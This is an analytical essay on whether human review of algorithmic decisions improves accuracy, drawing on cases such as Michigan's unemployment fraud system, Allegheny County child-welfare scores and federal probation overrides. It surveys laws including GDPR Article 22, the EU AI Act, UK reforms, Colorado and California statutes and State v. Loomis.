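**Caps on override rates.** The caps that some developers suggest, which range from 2 or 3 percent to 10 percent, limit good overrides as well as bad ones. A cap could do serious harm if the tool is bad. If 85 of every 100 fraud findings are wrong and reviewers may change only 10, at least 75 false accusations remain. An agency would do better to treat a high override rate as a reason to inspect both the officials and the software. In Allegheny County, workers rejected 34 percent of the mandatory labels, and some of those labels were wrong.

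Federal officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing, and the overrides still lowered accuracy. Requiring a written reason does little to prevent bad overrides if "long history of drug use" is an acceptable answer. A stricter form could list the facts already in the score and ask the officer to name one that is missing or wrong. Call workers who found a history that the tool had missed could have reported it this way, and double counting would have been easier to notice. The reasons would also help the agency find faults in the tool, and it should check the database if several workers report the same missing record in a week.

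**Second approval.** Federal overrides required a supervisor's approval, but that did not prevent the poor results either. A supervisor who reads the same file and worries about the same drinking problem may repeat the officer's mistake. In Allegheny County, the glitch left the mandatory label off some cases that should have had it, which allows a rough comparison. Workers investigated those cases about as often as cases with the label, so requiring approval may have had little effect. But the workers may also have made up for the missing label by reading the records carefully.

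Requiring a second approval to overrule the tool also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, which is sensible only if the tool is usually right. A consultant had advised Michigan to have an examiner review each of the system's recommendations and send the case to a manager if the examiner disagreed. That would have been better than no human check, but clearing someone would have taken an examiner more work than approving the accusation, even though most accusations were wrong.

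**A downward-only override rule** would let officials reduce a risk level but not raise it. It would have stopped more than 99 percent of the federal overrides and kept the small group that looked accurate. The rule is appealing where a high level means jail or a penalty. But in Allegheny County the most successful corrections were upward, for children whose scores were too low, and this rule would have blocked them. Lenient overrides aren't always accurate either. Nearly half of the overrides in the mid-Atlantic bail study were lenient, and most of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Which direction to allow depends on which errors the reviewer can detect and who suffers from them.

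The break-even rule most directly supports sending only some cases to a reviewer. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 50 of those errors are in 100 cases with contradictory records. A reviewer corrects 60 percent of the tool's wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 20 percent of its right ones.

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
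| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 180 | 220 |
| The 100 with contradictory records | 30 | 10 | 80 |

The same reviewer more than doubles the errors if she checks every file but cuts them by a fifth if she checks only the contradictory ones. Some evidence suggests that such selection can work. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a medical method that divides cases between a machine and human experts and is more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they call this analysis exploratory. In their earlier review, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and the apparent gain could have been due to chance.

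It is hard to choose which cases people should review. A rule that flags contradictory records would miss a family whose history the software had replaced with zeros, because the remaining data would look normal. An agency could guard against this by also sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases the rule doesn't flag. Michigan's agency could have started with people who had never answered the questionnaire, since not answering is poor evidence of fraud.

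**Tracking each reviewer.** If officials differ as much as the bail judges did, an agency would want to know whose overrides help. But a single official may make too few overrides to judge. An officer who assesses 60 people a year and overrides 10 percent of them makes six overrides. She would need almost seven years to make 40, and even then the estimated share that were right would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. Tracking would work better for whole offices, or for officials who decide thousands of cases.

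The record could also change behaviour for the worse. New arrests are easier to count than needless visits or needless jail, so an officer whose manager counts only arrests has a reason to raise everyone's supervision level. The record would need to include decisions that were too strict as well as those that were too lenient. For judges, it would also need to account for the selective labels problem, which is that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

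### Should agencies have to prove that review works?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have been asking too much of individual reviewers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and policies for particular tools. He argues that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argues that requiring a human check does harm by making a faulty tool seem acceptable and letting the agency or the vendor blame the reviewer.

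He proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. First, before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the tool is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency should not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency would publish this explanation and evidence, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

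Michigan shows why this is appealing. The agency would have had to explain how software that could not determine intent could decide that someone had committed intentional fraud, and to justify ignoring its consultant's advice to have an examiner review the decisions. A reviewer with a queue of cases and a set of logic trees was in no position to raise either question.

One objection is that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers, since the call workers in Allegheny County corrected many low scores and the Colorado teams used their scores well. Under his proposal, an agency could cite such results as evidence. But they may not carry over to an office with less time, different records or a different tool, and an agency can't observe how its own staff will use a tool until they have it. A strict reading of his proposal would therefore prevent the trial needed to satisfy it. A limited pilot,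 with random assignment as in Colorado, would be a sensible exception.

The proposal also holds the new system to a standard that the old one never had to meet. If an agency cannot prove that its staff will use a score well, they will go on deciding without it, perhaps less accurately. In Colorado, withholding the score would have meant more children hospitalized with injuries. A fair review would compare the decisions made by the tool and its reviewers with the agency's current decisions, not with perfect ones.

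Public approval may also produce a tool that is acceptable but useless. In Pennsylvania, years of opposition left judges with a sentencing tool they hardly looked at. Supporters of Green's proposal could reply that a useless tool does less harm than a dangerous one, and that the public is entitled to reject a tool for reasons other than accuracy.

The Allegheny glitch arose when the tool ran on live data, so requiring approval before use would not have caught it. To catch such a glitch, an agency would have to keep comparing the scores its workers see with recalculated ones, and report the results to whoever approved the tool.

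## What do laws on human review require, and does the evidence apply to them?

The laws below specify when someone can have a review, who starts it and what the reviewer must do. None adopts Green's idea that agencies should have to prove that their human oversight works. Few cover the probation decisions in the override studies, and several create a kind of review that those studies did not test.

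Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Police and other criminal justice authorities instead follow Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. The UK kept both rules when it left the EU, then rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk.

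In the United States, most of the new law comes from the states. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters. California has privacy rules on automated decisions, summarised in the law firm Taft's *Reminder* (2026), and a new law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947, described in the National Law Review. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a risk score used in sentencing.

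| Rule | Trigger | Who starts the review | What the reviewer must do | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation, unless an exception allows automation; then usually the person affected | Intervene, and let the person give their view and contest the decision | In force; changes under negotiation |
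| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decision with an adverse legal effect or a significant effect | The authority, unless a law allows automation; then the person affected | Intervene; national law fills in the details | In force through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | The organisation using it | Understand the output and be able to disregard, override or stop it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
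| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The person affected | Explain the decision; no duty to reconsider it | Depends on the same high-risk list |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person affected | Intervene, hear the person and allow a challenge | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| UK Data Protection Act, sections 50A–50D (criminal justice) | The same, if the effect is adverse | The person affected or, in listed situations, the authority | As above, or reconsider with meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
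| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that a tool "materially influenced" | The person affected | Examine primary evidence and not default to the output | From 1 January 2027; enforcement restricted |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision in which a tool replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment | The person affected, by opting out or appealing | Interpret the output, weigh other information, have power to change the decision | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
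| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on a tool | The employer | Corroborate the output | From 1 July 2027 |
| *State v. Loomis* | A COMPAS risk score at sentencing | The judge, in every case | Give reasons that support the sentence without the score | Wisconsin precedent since 2016 |

### How much of this is in force?

Regulators enforce Article 22. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a substantial fine on an online platform that deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human assessment. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, and the company could still appeal. This is probably the €825 million fine on Uber that Rijo (2026) links to Article 22 in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

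The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. The digital rights campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of the member governments' position left out the change. The governments agreed a final position in October 2026, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

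Violations in the first weeks of Colorado's law will probably go unpunished. In April 2026 a federal court approved an order that stops the state's attorney general from acting on violations until 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the plaintiff, Elon Musk's company xAI, has 28 days to make that request once Colorado adopts its final regulations, which were still unfinished in the autumn. xAI's challenge could also delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the rights in the Act, so someone whose request for a review goes unanswered can't sue under it.

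### The incentive to put a person in every decision

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to Article 22: the person consents, a contract makes automation necessary, or a law authorises it. Outside those exceptions, an organisation can still use the tool if a human really takes the decision.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR bans automated decisions or only lets people object to them. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines this question. The answer affects accuracy because a ban puts a human into every decision, while a right to object brings one in only when someone objects. The EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a ban in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit agency. It also held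 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests.

California similarly exempts businesses from its rules on automated decisions if a reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, because the tool then hasn't replaced human judgment. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office, notes that in UK law, too, human review both helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is a duty in its own right.

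These rules encourage human sign-off in every case, which is the hardest kind of review to do well when the tool is good. A reviewer who sees only contested decisions may find errors in a much larger share of them, so she can meet the break-even rule more easily.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its limits on automated decisions. Since *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the new rules into force, organisations can automate most significant decisions if they inform people, hear their objections and let them ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The change could improve accuracy when a tool is good, because reviewers have fewer chances to overturn correct decisions. But it also leaves people to discover a bad tool's errors themselves, and in Michigan only about 7 percent of those accused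 of fraud appealed.

### What makes a review meaningful?

Colorado's definition is the most detailed. The reviewer must have training and authority, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations and main factors. These requirements fit the evidence quite well. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they could open the underlying records. Developers must also disclose a tool's known limitations, which should help reviewers decide how much to trust it.

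The ban on defaulting to the tool's output is harder to interpret. If it only means that the reviewer should look at the evidence before agreeing, it is sensible. But it could also mean that she should form her own view from scratch and give the tool no special weight. She would then have to combine all the information in her head, which people tend to do worse than formulas. Meehl's advice was closer to defaulting. He recommended accepting the formula's answer unless there is a fact as clear as a broken leg.

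UK law is less specific about what "meaningful" requires. Ministers can define the term by regulation, and anyone assessing whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on draft guidance in spring 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in November. A code that courts will have to take into account is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

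The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the requirement for meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many are probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that these employers often don't realise it, so they may not tell applicants that they can ask for human review.

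A regulator can't identify a token review from how often the reviewer agrees with the tool. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A perfect reviewer would change those 50 and agree with the other 950. Someone who changed 50 decisions at random would also agree with 950, but would correct only two or three errors and create about 47 new ones, nearly doubling the total. A third reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would leave the original 50 errors, fewer than the random reviewer. To judge the reviews, the regulator would have to find out which changes were right.

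### Would these laws help anyone in the override studies?

If the man who scored 4 points and was raised to high by his probation officer lived in the EU, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive would not help him, because an officer made the decision and the automated part of it was in the man's favour. He might prefer a right to be classified by his score. Laws on human review protect people from a tool's decision, but nearly everyone with a federal override was worse off because a human had disagreed with the tool.

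The criminal justice rules seldom apply, even where a tool is harsher than the officer. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance written before the 2026 changes, says that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are rare in law enforcement. The rules don't cover a score that an officer or judge considers along with other facts.

The American state laws do not cover criminal justice. Colorado's Act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but it exempts most decisions by health-care organisations subject to the federal health privacy law. It also excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". An agency with a system like Michigan's could try to rely on that exclusion, even though the Act covers public benefits and Michigan is the clearest case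 in which almost any review would have reduced errors.

Of the laws on human review, the AI Act has requirements closest to what the override studies examined. It classes as high-risk some tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, although a simple points formula might not count as AI. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. Federal and Canadian officers had this power, so the evidence about them applies fairly directly. It suggests that the power does little harm to overall accuracy if officials use it rarely, but more if they apply it to whole categories of people. Article 14 also asks developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but none of the override studies tested whether this awareness improves decisions.

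### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges, including fleeing a traffic officer, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned that rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because the company kept its method secret, and that a prediction based on group data denied him an individualised sentence.

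The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. Judges can't use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. The report that contains the score must also warn of the tool's weaknesses, including doubts about whether it treats minority defendants fairly.

The court relied on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score. In Virginia, the nearest test of that safeguard, judges often disagreed, but the tool did not detectably improve public safety, and black defendants received harsher sentences than others with the same score. Those judges didn't work under the *Loomis* limits, which might help. But the warning is much the same for every defendant, so it doesn't help a judge identify which scores to distrust. A judge can also nearly always name a reason for a sentence other than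 the score, such as the seriousness of the offence, just as federal officers could nearly always write a reason for an override.

### How a request differs from an override

Officers override scores they have already decided are wrong, whereas people request reviews of results they consider bad for them, and someone else must then judge whether those results are also wrong.

Federal overrides also differ from reviews on request in their direction. More than 99 percent of them moved people to a higher risk level, whereas someone who asks for a review wants a lower level, or wants the loan or the job. The best federal evidence on downward changes comes from 175 people whom officers moved to low risk, who had fewer than half the new arrests expected. That result is not a good guide to reviews on request, because the officers chose those 175 people themselves, while a reviewer has to deal with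 everyone who asks. The lenient overrides in the mid-Atlantic bail study are another reason for caution, since most of those judges did worse than the algorithm.

However, requests for review can bring new information. Federal officers often relied on facts that the score already included, but an applicant may know that a debt on her credit file belongs to someone else. In 15 percent of Michigan's reversals in cases with staff involvement, staff had learned something new after reaching the claimant.

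The laws differ in how much of this information people can present. The GDPR and UK law give people a chance to explain their side. Colorado lets them correct inaccurate data but not predictions or scores, so a woman could have the debt removed but couldn't demand a different score by arguing that she is more reliable than her score suggests. The Law Enforcement Directive requires at least a right to human intervention, but that minimum doesn't mention hearing the person.

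UK criminal justice law also allows a review that doesn't involve the person affected. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, the authority can withhold the usual rights, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That reviewer may have nothing to read except the file the decision was based on. Supervisors who approve overrides are in the same position, and their approval didn't prevent the poor federal results.

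The number of cases reviewed matters as much as their direction. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions she reviews and reverses 15 percent of the right ones. If she reviews all 1,000, errors rise to 220. Now suppose that 300 of the decisions are adverse and that 7 percent of the people who receive them ask for a review, as in Michigan. She then reviews 21 cases. If the tool was wrong in 20 percent of them, she adds less than one error on balance, and if it was wrong in 40 percent, she removes about two. Even if she decided all 21 cases wrongly, accuracy across the 1,000 decisions would fall by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

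Huq's worry about accuracy therefore applies much less to review on request than to sign-off in every case, at least while few people ask for review. More may ask under the new laws. Colorado's, for example, requires a plain-language notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome, which many people in Michigan did not get. Appeals that only one side can bring can still add errors overall, as an earlier example showed, but only in proportion to the number of people who appeal.

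A probation officer risks blame if someone whose risk level she lowered commits a crime. A lender's employee risks blame for approving a bad loan, but if she upholds the refusal of a loan that would have been repaid, nobody will find out. Both have reason to be strict, so a company's reviewers may uphold too many refusals. Colorado's Act adds to the problem by requiring businesses to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." It does not define the phrase, so a business could argue that a careful review costs more than a small loan would earn.

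### Opt-outs and dismissals

California's opt-out removes the tool from the decision, so the research that followed Meehl is more relevant to it than the override studies. In that research, formulas usually did at least as well as people working without them. Someone with an unusual history could still benefit from having a human decide. So could someone who correctly expects a bad score, though in that case the decision may become less accurate.

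A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides a human appeal. An appeal is probably better for accuracy, since the tool still handles the uncontested cases and the reviewer can see its output. It is also likely to be cheaper than running a second process without the tool.

Under SB 947, the employee doesn't have to ask for a review. If an employer relies primarily on a tool to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use any output the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer can only block a penalty. The closest evidence comes from Michigan, where reviewers rechecked accusations generated by a computer. Under the break-even rule, the reviewer reduces errors only if most of the dismissals she blocks were wrong, though a smaller share is enough to justify the review if wrongly dismissing someone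 is worse than wrongly keeping them.

Corroboration may also be too easy, because the law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the output relies on an attendance log that wrongly shows a worker missed three shifts, the reviewer could corroborate it with the same log and never ask her supervisor, who might have caught the mistake.

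### No duty to show that review works

Colorado's Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviews make decisions more accurate. From 2028 the attorney general must report every year on enforcement, including how many actions the office filed and how many businesses it gave time to fix a violation, but the report needn't include how many reviews changed a decision or whether the changes were right. Under SB 947 an employer may have to prove that a human reviewed a dismissal, which would show only that the procedure was followed. The AI Act makes some organisations describe their human oversight before they use a high-risk system, but a description doesn't show whether the oversight works. The UK provisions require safeguards but don't require evidence of their results, though the forthcoming code could recommend measuring them. The summaries by Taft and the National Law Review don't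 suggest that California's rules go further.

Yet reviews on request can be easier to evaluate than overrides. A lender doesn't learn whether someone it refused would have repaid, which is the selective labels problem again, but it does find out if a reviewer reverses the refusal. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10 percent, and its reviewers reverse 200 refusals for people whose scores implied a 16 percent chance. If the reviewers know nothing that the score leaves out, about 32 of the 200 will default. If only 24 (12 percent) default, the reviewers have found people who are safer than their scores suggest but still don't meet the lender's standard. If 16 (8 percent) default, the group as a whole meets the standard and the reviews have corrected real mistakes.

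With 200 people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so a lender would need several hundred more reversals to distinguish these possibilities reliably. The scores of refused applicants may also be less accurate, because the lender has rarely seen how such people repay. The test doesn't cover refusals that the reviewers upheld. To check those, the lender would have to approve a small random sample and see who repaid. Colorado already requires businesses to keep compliance records for three years, so adding the original output, the reviewer's decision and the later outcome would be a modest burden.

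## If review costs some accuracy, can a right to it still be justified?

A right to human review could be worth having even if it made decisions slightly less accurate overall. Its defenders want people to have a hearing and an explanation, and want someone to consider the individual case and answer for the result. Some also want to limit the power of whoever runs the system. Huq (2020) considers arguments of these kinds and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision.

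Giving people a hearing may add few errors. In the earlier example of one-sided appeals, 160 people appealed and total errors rose from 200 to 204. The hearings make up for those four extra errors if each is worth at least a fortieth as much as avoiding one error. The reviewer who signed off on all 1,000 decisions added 20 errors without hearing anyone. The value of a hearing is therefore a much better argument for review on request than for routine sign-off, although this comparison ignores who suffers from the extra errors.

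### Being heard

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with welfare recipients after New York City stopped their payments without a full hearing. *Contestability and Law*, a slide presentation from Columbia University, notes that the Court treated the opportunity to be heard as fundamental to due process.

Huq doubts that taking part has enough value in itself to justify a right. Legislatures change people's rights all the time without hearing from everyone affected. Even defendants who represent themselves must follow strict formalities, so they can't take part however they like. A hearing can also be humiliating, because a welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He adds that if people are really hoping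 for mercy, nobody has a right to it.

The point about humiliation counts against compulsory hearings, but much less against a right to ask for a hearing, because a claimant who would rather deal with a machine can choose not to ask.

A hearing may also bring out a fact that changes the result. Huq replies that if a tool ignores something relevant, the agency should add it to the tool, and that correcting one case at a time may delay that change. This is good advice for common facts, but it can't help with facts as rare as Meehl's broken leg. Someone has to be able to raise those in the individual case.

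### Does a hearing help people accept bad news?

The psychologist Tom Tyler and others argue that people obey the law more readily when officials treat them fairly, which includes listening to them. On this view, known as procedural justice, a hearing can be useful even if the person loses. Huq cites *Trust in the Law*, Tyler and Yuen Huo's 2002 book about the police and courts, which reports considerable evidence that people defer more to officials they see as fair and trustworthy. He also notes that Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the evidence for this effect in a 2017 review.

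A link between feeling fairly treated and obeying the law doesn't show that one causes the other. People who already trust the courts may be more likely to remember a hearing as fair and to comply with the result. People who win may also remember the hearing as fairer. A better test would take people who were all going to receive the same adverse decision, give a random half of them a hearing first, and compare how many in each group accepted the decision and what they did over the next year.

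Even a positive result wouldn't show that the listener has to be human. Research on police and courts mostly compares better and worse treatment by people. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who largely agrees with Huq, reports that customers who use eBay's fully automated tool for settling disputes are more inclined to come back than those who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence, since frequent buyers are more likely both to have a dispute and to return. But it gives some reason to doubt that people will resent any process without a human in it.

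Accepting a decision isn't always good, either. In Michigan, a friendly examiner who followed the same faulty rules as the computer might have persuaded people to accept false accusations of fraud. Fewer of them would then have appealed, and the fault might have taken longer to fix.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons. The Supreme Court turns down most cases without explanation, and a trial judge may overrule an objection with a single word. He also argues that automated decisions have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the tool's goals and data. Because those reasons are fixed in code, officials may find them harder to distort afterwards.

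Citron is much less confident about what ends up in the code. She argues that programmers inevitably change legal rules when they translate them into software, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts can't review. Michigan's software treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intentional fraud. There was presumably a reason for that rule, but it didn't apply to a claimant who had never seen the questionnaire.

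Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, considers a judge who knows the facts but is unsure what she ought to do. Cox argues that if the judge handles that doubt rationally, her written opinion will generally not match how she reached the decision, even if she is honest and her reasons are good. Demanding complete and faithful explanations therefore doesn't favour human judges over machines.

It is also getting easier for officials to give reasons without thinking about the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that generative AI can supply an overworked official with both a recommendation and the reasons for it. It asks whether officials can delegate the duty to think about a case. If they can, a right to written reasons may soon do little to ensure that an official has considered the case.

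People who want to challenge a decision need a more specific explanation. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* asks whether explanations should be general or specific, whether they must reflect what the system really did, and whether courts should use simpler systems even if they are somewhat less accurate. A man who learns only that "criminal history" raised his score has little to challenge, but if he sees the list of arrests the tool counted, he may notice that one isn't his.

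Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes a case for human decisions that doesn't depend on reasons or accuracy. She thinks that when someone faces life in prison, or an insurer refuses to cover life-saving treatment, a person who understands what is at stake should make the decision and communicate it. In her view, leaving it to a machine denies respect to the person affected, even if human experts agree that the machine was right. She adds that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their own capacity for moral judgment.

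Huq's point about humiliation doesn't fully answer her, because she is talking about what people owe each other, which may differ from what feels comfortable. Her argument is fairly narrow, since she limits the right to some high-stakes decisions and wants public debate to determine which. The right would do little for someone disputing a parking fine, and an examiner who approves accusations in a few seconds wouldn't satisfy it, because that examiner takes no moral responsibility for the decision.

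A judge can take responsibility for a decision without often overruling the tool. If the tool is accurate, she could usually accept its score, explain the result to the defendant in person and answer for it, with very little loss of accuracy. But she must be free to reach a different result, because otherwise she would only be announcing a decision already determined by the score.

### Being treated as an individual

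Many people object to being judged by what others like them have done. Huq answers that governments routinely rely on such generalisations, as when they require seatbelts or vaccinations, and that any prediction about one person has to draw on evidence about others. A tool can also take in a lot of information about the individual, while a human can judge by stereotypes. Instead of treating people with a sex-offence conviction as individuals, the federal officers put nearly all of them at the high risk level.

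He accepts that the objection has more force when the government is assigning blame for something in the past. To explain why, he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and thinks she sees a blue screen. If the screen was another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Only her belief depended on the colour of the screen at that moment.

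The difference matters for punishment. Suppose 90 percent of the passengers on a night bus usually travel without a ticket, and inspectors fine everyone on board. They are right nine times out of ten, but buying a ticket no longer protects anyone from a fine, so nobody has a reason to buy one. Huq concedes this loss of deterrence but thinks it is the state's problem, not the individual's. It seems to be the individual's problem too, because a passenger who obeyed the law and bought a ticket is still fined.

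According to Huq, governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, where this problem doesn't arise. Michigan's fraud findings, however, were about past conduct and carried a penalty. People facing such accusations have a strong claim to a decision based on evidence about what they did, whether a person or a machine makes it. The claim is weaker for the probationer with 4 points, since his risk level is a forecast.

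*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends individual treatment for predictions as well. It points out that one lender's rule may use an applicant's postcode or family while another's doesn't, so the same person can get a loan under one rule and not the other. A refusal therefore reflects the lender's choice of rule as well as the applicant's record. Lenders can't give everyone the rule that suits them best, but they could give an applicant the right to argue that the rule is a poor guide in her case, without guaranteeing that she will succeed.

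### Checking the power of one system

Automation makes government power easier to use. Huq grants that requiring a human step can slow its use, and that this may be desirable for something like lethal drones. In a less extreme example, Psyche reports that the Michigan unemployment agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million under its automated fraud system. If an examiner had needed to spend half an hour on each accusation, the agency could not have made nearly as many. The same delay would be harmful if it held up every payment to people who qualified, so a review required for this purpose belongs before a penalty.

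Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* argues that technical complexity and claims of trade secrecy protect AI decision-making systems from outside scrutiny, and that these systems could enable control across a whole society.

Huq shares some of this concern but doubts that individual rights can do much about it. Scattered people with little money are unlikely to challenge a state or a large company effectively. He points to fifty years of criminal procedure rights in the United States, during which the government often found other ways to apply pressure. He also points to consent-based privacy laws, under which people give up their data for very little. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

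One reply is to let people act together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, as well as other ways for people to use their individual rights collectively. A tenants' organisation could challenge a background check that confuses people with similar names, and would be more likely to be able to afford an expert than any single tenant. Its members would still need to know that the tool existed and had been used on them.

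### Which errors matter, and who pays for them

US criminal law already accepts more wrong verdicts overall in order to protect defendants. Suppose that in each of 100 trials, the evidence makes it 80 percent likely that the defendant is guilty. Convicting all 100 defendants would lead to 20 wrong verdicts, and acquitting them all would lead to 80. If a one-in-five chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt, the law requires acquitting them all. That makes sense only if convicting an innocent person is more than four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Huq uses the reasonable doubt standard to show that the law tolerates errors, but the standard also shows that the law doesn't simply minimize the number of errors.

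Someone who thinks a wrongful high-risk label is worse than a missed one can support appeals that increase total errors without contradiction. This argument only supports review that removes harsh labels. It can't justify the federal probation overrides, nearly all of which moved people to a higher risk level.

Review that makes decisions less accurate also harms people who have no part in the appeal, such as future victims. Huq gives another example of harm to bystanders, from Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under public pressure and went back to having people choose where to look, which found far fewer defective pipes. Because the decisions were about pipes, the change gave no one a hearing, and it left families whose defective pipes went undetected worse off.

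Appeals can also be unfair to some of the people they are supposed to help. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when elites get human attention while everyone else gets the automated version, and uses content moderation as one case study. In the earlier example of unequal appeals, both groups started with 50 errors, but 23 remained among the well off and 41 among the poor.

How serious this is depends partly on whether the benefit is limited. If one person's success takes nothing from anyone else, the poor are still better off with appeals, which removed nine of the errors in their cases. But when the benefit is limited, as with housing assistance and university places, a well-off applicant who wins an appeal she should have lost may push out someone who deserved the place and never appealed.

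Agencies can reduce the gap by making it easier to ask for a review. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people and found that they wanted help contesting decisions and clarity about who was responsible. Agencies can also fix faults for everyone, including people who don't ask. If one fault caused half of each group's errors in the example, fixing it for everyone would shrink the gap from 18 errors to nine.

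### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Besides being calibrated in the statistical sense, the tool must avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He offers the idea tentatively and accepts that machines are currently unsuitable for decisions with a moral element, which make up much of what courts do.

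His Psyche essay explains how such a right might work. A mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce it, because the people who sue are not a representative sample of those the tool has harmed. The review would check how many errors the tool makes and whether vulnerable groups bear more of them. The designers would also have to justify their choices against the best available technology, a much tougher requirement than the industry's usual standards, which a bad tool could meet if its competitors were just as bad.

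Coglianese supports this approach and describes it as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Agencies would have to test their tools before using them and audit them repeatedly afterwards. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to have a machine decide, especially where they now wait years for an official to do so.

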